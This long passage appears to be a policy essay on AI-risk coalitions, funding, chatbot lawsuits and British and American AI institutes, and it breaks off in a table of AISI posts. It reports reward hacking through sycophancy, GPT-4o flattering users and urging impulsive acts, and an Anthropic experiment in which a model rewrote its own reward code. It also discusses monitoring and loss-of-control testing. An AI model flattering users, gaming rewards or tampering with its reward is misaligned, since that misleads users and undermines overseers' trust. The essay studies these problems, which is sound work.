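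The signatories have very different reasons. In an earlier letter to the American president, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and another pastor, Rodriguez, say that nearly all religious traditions warn against a world where nobody needs to work, and hope that America will lead in "beneficial AI innovation". Ekō, an international campaigning group, is collecting public signatures for a petition also called *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In it, the group attacks billionaires and blames AI for higher energy and healthcare bills, which none of the principles mentions. Joe Allen, a former editor at Bannon's *War Room*, told NBC that the signatories ranged from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "quasi-Luddites" like himself.

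### The 33 principles and who endorsed them

The Declaration groups its principles under five themes:

| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off-switch for powerful systems; no superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies or bailouts; democratic support for major changes to work and society |
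| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No emotional exploitation of children; mental-health testing of chatbots before release |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; a right to delete personal data from training sets |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability for developers and deployers; criminal penalties for some executives |

Some news reports, including the one in Dawn, counted 34 principles, probably because the institute's working draft listed one of them twice.

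More than 40 organisations backed the Declaration at its launch, and by 5 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 313, along with more than 900 individuals. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, endorsed it. So did Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, who comes from the accountability side. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO's technology institute also signed. Supporters among religious and social conservatives include the Institute for Family Studies and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals.

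Gathering signatures is easier than getting the signatories to campaign together, and many of the 313 organisations are small businesses or local groups with no obvious role in AI policy. But the core of the list is unusual because some unions and some of the scientists behind the 2023 warnings signed the same demands in 2026. Those warnings came mostly from scientists and executives, and unions were among the critics of the Bletchley Park summit that followed.

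### Which principles serve both aims

A shared document can hold two separate lists of demands. Two hypothetical failures help show how much the demands in this one overlap. In the first, an employer's screening software rejects a qualified applicant because of her race. In the second, an AI agent that writes code for a bank disables the program that monitors it.

Several principles would help with both. Under Failure Transparency, people should be able to find out why a system caused harm and who is responsible. The applicant could learn whether the vendor's model or the employer's settings were at fault, and the bank could learn why the agent acted as it did. The No Liability Shield principle would stop the employer and the bank from blaming the machine, which addresses part of what Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. Under Capability Honesty, neither vendor could exaggerate what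 its product does or hide what it does badly. Meaningful Human Control would let a recruiter reverse the rejection and an operator overrule the agent.

On a generous reading, about a dozen of the 33 principles pass this test, mostly under the fifth theme, but they do not serve the two aims equally well. Developer Liability lets the applicant sue for the job she lost, and the threat of such suits may make vendors more careful. After an extinction there would be nobody to sue, and the damages from a disaster well short of extinction could far exceed what any company could pay. Existential-risk work therefore depends more on measures that apply before any harm occurs, such as the principle requiring independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them.

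Other principles serve mainly one aim. The rules against superintelligence and against systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown are existential-risk work and don't help the applicant. The off-switch doesn't help the applicant either, since software can still discriminate while it is on. The rules on chatbot labels, addictive design, personal data and professional duties are mostly accountability work. They would also count as existential-risk work if Kasirzadeh is right that smaller harms can accumulate into a collapse, but probably few signatories endorsed them for that reason.

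The Personal Liability principle covers both aims. Under it, executives could face criminal punishment over banned systems aimed at children or over systems that cause a catastrophe. These are two separate demands, since a legislature could easily pass either without the other. Principles such as Shared Prosperity and Defense of Family and Community Bonds don't strictly belong to either kind of work. They are included because unions and churches care about them, and they probably helped bring those groups in.

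### What the Declaration leaves out

None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, race, policing, hiring or software that manages workers. The closest are general requirements that AI be "trustworthy" and not curtail individual liberty. The AFL-CIO's technology institute endorsed the principles but attached a supplement on discrimination and labour rights. The principles also leave out copyright, the energy and water that data centres use, and every military use of AI except control of weapons of mass destruction.

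The most likely reason the Declaration makes no demand about racial bias is that some of its signatories on the right would have refused to sign it, whereas child safety, jobs and monopolies anger people in both parties. The Future of Life Institute has therefore widened its agenda to include present harms that conservatives and progressives agree on, rather than those AI ethics researchers have studied longest. Encode's apparent goals for 2026 show a similar shift. If this is the usual pattern, applicants and defendants assessed unfairly by an algorithm may gain little when existential-risk campaigners take up present harms.

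Several leading civil-rights and privacy groups have not endorsed the Declaration, including the ACLU and EPIC, which were both due to send people to New Orleans. EPIC, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, MediaJustice and the National Employment Law Project signed a joint statement published by the AI Now Institute, together with dozens of other accountability groups. The Economic Security Project signed both texts, so the two alliances overlap at least slightly. A signature can be missing for mundane reasons, such as a slow legal department, and Heritage has not signed the Declaration either. But the Declaration contains the least for the groups that work most on discrimination.

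The text is also vague in places. It would prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, but does not specify who would decide whether that consensus exists. Stix and Maas warned that such vagueness lets people sign a promise and carry on as before. The criminal penalties and the right to delete data are specific enough to avoid this problem.

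### What the poll measured

The institute published a poll alongside the Declaration, based on an online survey of 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 80% preferred AI with humans in charge and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. Of those who voted in 2024, 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's chose the first option.

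The 80% is less informative than it looks because each option contained several positions. According to the exact wording in the institute's *AI Principles* (2026), the first option combined human control, limits on concentrated power, protection of children and families, privacy rights and accountable companies. The second combined speed, light rules, narrow liability and leaving decisions to the market. A parent worried only about chatbots and a physicist worried only about extinction would both have chosen the first.

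The ratings of individual principles are more useful. Agreement was highest, at 85%, for giving humans the authority and ability to understand, limit and override AI. (The press release lists a different principle as the most popular, at 83%.) Agreement was lowest, at 69%, for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it; 9% were against this and about a quarter were unsure. Only 45% strongly agreed with that prohibition, while 69% strongly agreed that operators need a way to shut down powerful systems promptly.

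So the demand that most clearly belongs to existential-risk work was the least popular of the principles for which the institute reports results, although more than two-thirds of voters accepted it. This fits the Seismic Foundation's finding and helps explain why the institute would want to present that demand together with the others. Since the principles do not mention discrimination, the poll cannot show how popular a demand about it would have been. Respondents could also agree with every principle, as in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, so the results do not show which problem they would want a legislature to address first.

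### From signatures to a standing coalition

On 15 September 2026, more than 50 organisations launched a standing alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it. Project Liberty is the businessman Frank McCourt's campaign to give people more control over their data and online lives. McCourt and Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, are two of the coalition's five co-founders. Its members include AI Safety Asia, the AI Whistleblowers Initiative, the Atlantic Council and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a network of policy experts and human-rights advocates.

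The coalition wants to coordinate AI policy at state, federal and international level, design systems that are "safe, open, and fair", bring together countries other than the United States and China, test campaign messages, and create demand for better AI products. This is more ambitious than the Declaration. It is also more likely to cause disagreements, because the coalition has to decide which bills its lobbyists work on, whereas a list of principles can grow without its signatories giving anything up.

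The steering committee will strongly influence such decisions. Its members are the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network, the Montreal research institute Mila and Ergo Impact. It includes no union, church or civil-rights group, although unions and churches gave the Declaration much of its political weight. The organisations with money and technical expertise have so far kept control of the scope.

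### AlgorithmWatch's case for staying with accountability

AlgorithmWatch accepts that AI poses long-term risks but objects to centring the debate on superintelligence. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) give several reasons on the group's behalf in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*.

The first is that talk of superintelligence makes it seem inevitable. Someone guesses that such systems will arrive, others plan around the guess, and soon everyone making policy takes it as given. People then argue about how to align superintelligence with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it, or for whom. Loi and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence.

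This is a reasonable criticism of AI companies, but it applies poorly to many existential-risk campaigners, who have spent years asking governments to prevent what they are accused of regarding as inevitable. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute wanted to stop training runs, and the Declaration would prohibit superintelligence unless scientists and the public approve.

The second reason concerns expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability, which longtermists often use to compare options. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people now for certain or reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If a trillion people might live in the future, the second option also saves 1,000 lives on average. If ten trillion might live, it saves 10,000, so the decision depends on how many people might live in the future, which nobody can check.

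Loi and colleagues argue that the probabilities in this calculation are much less reliable than they look, because they come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened. They also defend the Kantian view that a person's dignity is not a quantity, so no number of future people can outweigh it. Including the far future in the calculation, they argue, makes almost any violation of a living person's rights look unimportant. They accept that accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but think "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while one side uses a method that is bound to rank the other side's concerns last.

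Their third reason is political. Like Sætra and Danaher, they think concern about a distant catastrophe is an easy way for a company to look responsible. Loi and colleagues also describe how existential-risk money reaches government. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access, but they offer no evidence that the fellow changed what Heinrich did or helped him get the role.

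The best reply is that worrying about extinction doesn't require longtermism. About eight billion people are alive now, so even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. One can also make the argument in AlgorithmWatch's own terms. People alive today have a right to life, and a company that exposes all of them to a serious risk of death without asking them seems to violate it. On that view, testing frontier models for loss of control is human-rights work. The probabilities are uncertain, but governments prepare for nuclear war and new pandemics, whose probabilities are also uncertain.

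Loi and colleagues could answer that 80 million expected deaths would still far outweigh a few thousand unfair rejections, so the reply does not solve their problem of priorities for anyone who decides everything by expected value. A person who thinks in terms of rights can hold that a government owes its citizens both protection from catastrophe and fair treatment, much as it owes them an army and courts. The government still has to divide its budget between these duties, but neither cancels the other.

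Progress in AI has also made the risk less speculative than it was in September 2025. According to NBC, by March 2026 AI systems were improving faster than scientists could write new tests for them in areas like mathematics. This makes a debate about much more capable systems harder to dismiss as a distraction, though it does not prove that loss of control is likely.

Loi and colleagues briefly make a stronger argument, in which human-rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with an existential threat. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They admit that it would take empirical research to establish how common this bias is. Their argument closely resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, and it gives AlgorithmWatch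 an existential-risk case for the work it already does.

AlgorithmWatch could also defend its focus on accountability work more simply, by pointing to its specialisation. It has built tools for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights, tested whether chatbots spread misinformation before German and Swiss elections, and investigated data centres and the conditions of the workers who train AI. Few groups can do this well, and AlgorithmWatch would probably add less to research on loss of control. That is reason enough for it to stick to accountability work, and it can do so without asking anyone else to stop talking about superintelligence.

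The Declaration provides some evidence for both sides of this dispute. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several accountability groups agreed on a text, so dialogue is evidently possible. But the text does not address discrimination, which is roughly what AlgorithmWatch would have predicted.

### Who pays for what

Two pools of philanthropic money support much of the work on each side. The larger funder of existential-risk work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Loi and colleagues put its spending on AI safety research at $336 million, citing a 2023 post on the web forum LessWrong, so the total must be considerably higher by now.

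The other pool is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations announced in October 2025. They include the MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla foundations and Omidyar Network, and they pledged $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, a large sum for a field that often describes itself as outspent, but accountability groups will receive only part of the money because Humanity AI also covers education, culture, the economy and security.

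AlgorithmWatch complains that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". These two totals don't show whether this is true, because one is money already spent, the other is money pledged, and they cover different things. A fair comparison would add up each side's grants for the same years and leave out work that belongs to neither, such as teaching people to use AI.

The foundations that support accountability work also consider future harms. A statement quoted in *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* warns in a single sentence about racially based risk scores that keep people in prison, the problem Encode started with, and about future "economic upheaval and job loss". It does not mention extinction. These funders, like the Declaration's religious and union signatories, worry mostly about a future in which people are alive but worse off.

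The Future of Life Institute has more freedom than most groups because it has its own money. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, donated tokens worth about $665 million on paper. The institute could therefore take up the issues of children and jobs without first persuading a grant-maker. Shortly before publishing the Declaration, it launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a planned budget of up to $8 million. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and Hardin says it is meant to take the AI debate "out of Washington and Silicon Valley".

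Much of that $8 million would presumably have gone to existential-risk work otherwise, so campaigning on present harms gained money. But a funder this rich can also shape the debate, which worries its critics. The NBC reporter who covered the Declaration disclosed that a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism paid for the job, and that the center had received money from the Future of Life Institute. According to the disclosure, neither organisation had any input into the article. Though disclosed, the arrangement is the sort of influence AlgorithmWatch has in mind when it says that those who control the long-term narrative also control a lot of money.

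AlgorithmWatch and Encode rely more on outside grants, so they can expand only into work their donors will fund. A foundation that funds work on discrimination may not want to fund work on loss of control. AlgorithmWatch's donors are mostly foundations that care about democracy and rights, which makes its narrow focus easier to sustain.

Omidyar Network comes closest to funding both kinds of work. It helps lead Humanity AI, has supported Encode, and sits on the coalition's steering committee with the Future of Life Institute. Its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, attended the New Orleans meeting and endorsed the Declaration. But it mainly funds work where the two agendas overlap. Its own programme concerns competition, privacy and AI governance, and it is not known as a large funder of technical research on loss of control.

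A broad coalition is also a good place to look for competition between existential-risk work and accountability work. When the Future of Life Institute spends money on child safety, accountability work gains a new donor. But the money and staff time that Omidyar Network puts into the coalition might otherwise have gone to a group that audits hiring software or fights risk scores in court. If such groups start to lose grants as the coalition grows, they will have better evidence than anyone had in 2023 for the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms.

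## Chatbot harms as a safety failure and a legal claim

The campaign groups looked for demands that both sides could support. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, already concerns both sides. Alignment researchers see it as a small example of a system trained towards the wrong goal, while several families suing OpenAI see it as a product defect that helped cause their relatives' deaths.

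### How a model learns to flatter

Companies want chatbots to be helpful, but helpfulness is hard to measure, so they partly measure whether people approve of the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works. The company first trains a model on examples of ideal responses, then repeats three steps many times:

1. The company gives the model a prompt, and the model generates responses.
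2. Reward signals rate each response. Some cover correctness or safety, and others cover whether users like the answer.
3. The company adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The weight given to each signal can determine which answer scores highest. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. In this invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.54. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. The order flips once approval counts for more than 37.5%. A company can therefore train a model to flatter users without ever telling it to.

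This is a form of reward hacking, because the model wins approval without giving the help that approval is supposed to measure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in its human evaluators instead of improving its answers. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had described much the same problem in a 2021 essay on how advanced AI might go wrong. Most people can tell when a chatbot is praising a silly plan, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a more capable system's report on its own safety was true or merely reassuring. Training on their approval could reward either kind of report.

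### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

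OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured how much people liked the model, which the training had just increased.

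OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and the next day began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. It is debatable whether GPT-4o had "goals" in any strong sense, but it plainly behaved in a way that OpenAI discouraged in its published rules. The comparison with loss of control is limited, though, because people noticed the flattery within days and the model did nothing to stop OpenAI from replacing it.

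### The families' lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design.

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). They also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. Because the cases settled, the families avoided a trial, but no jury decided whether the chatbots were defective.

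Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the *First Amended Complaint*, written by their law firm, Edelson PC, the Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make people emotionally dependent on it. They cite its memory for personal details, its human-like manner, its "heightened sycophancy" and its tendency to prolong conversations.

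They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss the subject, they say, but five days before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 OpenAI told the model to keep such conversations going and let users feel heard. In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. If so, some of the behaviour came from the company's written instructions rather than from training on approval.

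Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the April update that it later withdrew. The version the Raines call defective was therefore one OpenAI had considered normal, and after the withdrawal the company went back to an earlier version of the same model. The Raines think the fault dates from the model's launch, though a safety researcher might reasonably treat the April update as the failure and the return to the earlier version as the fix.

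### What the families have to prove

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the lawyers are applying old doctrines to conversations with software. One is strict liability for a defective design, under which a company can owe damages even if it took care. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Another is failure to warn of dangers that a company knew about or should have known about. The families also make both arguments as negligence claims, which require them to show carelessness.

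Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim of negligent undertaking. Under this doctrine, someone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it with reasonable care.

Strict liability could settle an unresolved argument between the two communities. Alignment researchers usually describe sycophancy as an accident, whereas the Raines say that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". Gebru and her co-authors made a similar complaint in 2023, that people who talk about uncontrollable machines excuse the companies. But a jury applying strict liability need not decide whether OpenAI intended the flattery, because a product can be unsafe by accident.

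Strict liability generally covers products, not services, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families could still argue negligence, but they would have to prove much more about what people inside the company knew and did.

### Where the cases stand

Two organisations have brought many of the suits: Tech Justice Law, which litigates over harm from technology, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that previously focused on social networks. In November 2025 they filed seven at once, for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). A Yale Law School project joined them in a suit over ChatGPT's advice on drugs, PPC Land (2026) reported.

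In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The families can share evidence and get common rulings on legal questions while keeping their own cases. By 1 December, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, and whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

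Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT contributed to violence against them or their relatives. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of people injured or killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI for failing to report the shooter after the company flagged her account. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

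### California's law on companion chatbots

In October 2025 California Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, which covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Since January 2026, operators have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators also need a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, for example by referring the user to a crisis line. If they know that a user is a minor, they must suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for at least $1,000 per violation.

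These duties mostly concern what surrounds the conversation. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier draft of the bill that would have restricted reward features that encourage excessive use. On the day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the products could foreseeably cause certain harms, including putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. That is very nearly a definition of sycophancy, so an alignment researcher could have helped a regulator test for it. Newsom objected that the bill might effectively ban minors from using such products.

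In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had been preparing a rival proposal, announced a joint ballot measure. It called for age estimation, parental controls and independent safety audits. Chatbot rules for children have since become a bargaining chip in Congress as well. SB 243 does not require operators to report on their crisis referrals until July 2027, so it is too early to say how well the law works.

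### What the two sides have taken from each other

The lawyers have borrowed vocabulary and documents from alignment work. "Sycophancy" was a research term before it appeared in complaints. In an amended complaint by Allan Brooks, a Canadian user (Tech Justice Law, 2025), the lawyers identify OpenAI's parent organisation as the publisher of its Model Specifications. Adler calls that document the core of the company's approach to alignment. A lawyer can use it as the company's own statement of how its product should behave.

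Published research could also help show that a danger was foreseeable. In 2023, before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

The lawsuits have produced some evidence that outside researchers could not easily get. Researchers can test a moderation system with invented messages, but they can rarely see how it handled one real person over several months. The Raines say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence. If those figures are right, the system detected the danger, but the company had no adequate rule for acting on it. This should interest people who hope to control advanced AI by monitoring it, because monitoring only helps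 if someone acts on what it detects.

The most valuable evidence may not have emerged yet. The Raines' lawyers expect to show that OpenAI's own safety team objected to GPT-4o's release and that Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's leading researchers, resigned over the release, according to Tech Justice Law (2025). Sutskever had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI. His public farewell didn't give that reason and expressed confidence in the company, so the lawyers still have to prove why he left. If they succeed, a product-liability trial would show how a leading laboratory treats warnings from its safety staff, which people worried about extinction also want to know.

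Researchers may never see much of this material, because evidence in a lawsuit goes to the other side's lawyers first. For instance, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that in April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of the man she accused of stalking her. A settlement can keep such records private permanently, so the families' interest in compensation may conflict with the researchers' interest in publication.

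Some organisations have cooperated. The Center for Humane Technology gave expert support to Garcia's lawyers, and its co-founder Tristan Harris had signed the 2023 pause letter. The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for protections for children that would suit many of these families. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), a lawyer in two of the October 2026 suits said that "the AI arms race must be stopped", which is close to what the pause letter demanded. But his clients' claims are about psychological harm to two people, and winning them would not stop the arms race.

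### Whether the same remedy would serve both

Even if sycophancy and loss of control have a common cause, the remedies may differ. Age checks are the clearest example. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists deaths in five of the first eight cases, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A perfect age check might have protected the two teenagers, but the three adults would still have had the same model. Crisis referrals and damages also don't change how the model is trained. A company could check ages, refer users in crisis and pay damages, and be no closer to controlling a more capable system.

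The best reply is that liability changes what companies test for before release. If flattery can lead to a large verdict against a company, the company has a reason to look for it and to listen when an expert tester thinks something is off. Those habits would be useful with more dangerous models too. The Raines and Brooks are also seeking injunctions, and a court order could change the product's design directly.

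The timing of OpenAI's reforms does not support this reply very well. The company promised to test for sycophancy in May 2025, three months before the Raines sued. Garcia's case against a competitor was already under way, but OpenAI attributed the change to its own failed launch. Embarrassment seems to have been enough to prompt the promise. Liability might matter more later, when a competitor is about to release a better model and someone proposes skipping the test.

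Liability for chatbot harms could also discourage some research. In a federal case that OpenAI wanted to pause, Judge Seeborg noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, according to the Daily Journal. A company that studies a danger carefully may therefore create evidence against itself. Negligence law partly corrects for this, since a company can also be liable for what it should have known. But the incentive is worrying for existential-risk work, which depends on laboratories looking for dangers that haven't harmed anyone yet.

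Fixing sycophancy would not necessarily fix related but more dangerous behaviors. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with political flattery. In 45 of 32,768 later trials, the model rewrote the code that set its own reward, although they had never trained it to do that. When they trained it not to game the earlier tasks, it tampered less often but did not stop. The setting was artificial and the rate was tiny, but the experiment is evidence that flattery and tampering can grow out of the same training, and that a company that has dealt with flattery can't assume it has dealt with tampering.

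People worried about extinction would like to use the courts before anything goes wrong. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt they can. American courts usually require a plaintiff with a concrete injury, and a possible future catastrophe has not injured anyone.

The suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 suggest a way round this. The states mainly accuse the company of misleading the public about how safe its products are. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states complain about sycophancy and the danger to children, but also about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states also cite a broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research,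 probably OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured for work on controlling superintelligent AI.

A claim of deception suits both kinds of work better than a claim over a death. The states only have to prove that OpenAI made misleading public statements about its products or precautions, not that a catastrophe is likely. Accountability lawyers can make a company answer for what it said, and existential-risk campaigners get a way to enforce a safety commitment that would otherwise be voluntary. But a company can avoid future claims of this kind by promising less.

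## Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States

Governments can test AI models before the public gets them, whereas courts usually deal with a chatbot only after someone has been hurt. Britain founded an institute to do this testing in November 2023, with a remit that ranged from biased answers to loss of human control. In February 2025 ministers removed bias from the remit and changed the name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute (AISI under either name). The United States renamed its institute four months later, and the new remit mentions neither discrimination nor loss of control.

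### A remit for all the risks

Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's job was to explore all the risks of AI, from social harms such as bias to the most extreme risks. Its remit was broader than the summit's, which concentrated on misuse and loss of control, according to the government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*.

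The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) names four things to test:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** how far a model helps someone plan a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.
- **Safety and security:** whether a determined attacker can get round a model's safeguards.
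- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

The government also suggested that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) might build tools to find bias in training data and help set up a way for the public to report harm. In February 2024 AISI announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts. Its stated remit therefore included both existential-risk work and accountability research. It could not hold companies to account itself, because it was not a regulator and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

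In practice, AISI published little on discrimination. It lists about two dozen posts from February 2024 to its renaming, and going by their titles and summaries, none is mainly about bias. Most concern testing methods, partnerships and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. One reports a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like. AISI's broadest invitation for accountability research was a call in October 2024 for grants of up to £200,000. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, notes that AISI invited applications on topics such as biased systems in transport and the emergency services.

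### What ministers dropped and kept

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as priorities, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But in the same release Kyle promised that AISI's work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. This fairly describes what AISI had published, but not what the government had asked it to do.

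Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on, and that his department dealt with discrimination elsewhere. He gave as examples the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing ways to reduce bias, and work on AI assurance (checking that systems do what their makers promise). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no evidence of what the public expected.

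Meyer suspected another reason, that Britain was aligning itself with President Trump. That week Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration from the Paris AI summit, which referred to inclusive AI, and Vice President JD Vance had told the summit he was there to talk about opportunity, not safety. Kyle similarly said in Munich that Britain rejects "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Oddly, he also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which was not one of the four things AISI had set out to test but was a favourite subject of the Trump administration. The evidence is circumstantial, but Meyer's explanation accounts for the wording better than public expectations do.

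AISI kept working on loss of control, although the press release did not mention it either and Meyer concluded that AISI had probably dropped it too. In both of his later statements, Kyle cited the international safety report that Yoshua Bengio leads and warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In March, AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for loss of control.

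### What AISI has published since

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two took over much of the old work on societal impacts. AISI set up the societal resilience team partly because chatbots had influenced young people towards self-harm, a problem the families suing OpenAI also describe. The team concentrates on sectors where people meet AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". Job applicants rejected by software are in that position, but discrimination is not among the risks it lists.

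AISI published roughly 70 posts between the renaming and late October 2026, many of them about software tools or partnerships. The counts below are approximate because some posts fit more than one subject.

| Subject | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on users | 4 | Whether chatbots misinform voters (September 2025); how models persuade (December 2025); how a user's phrasing affects sycophancy (April 2026); whether models admit to being AI (June 2026) |
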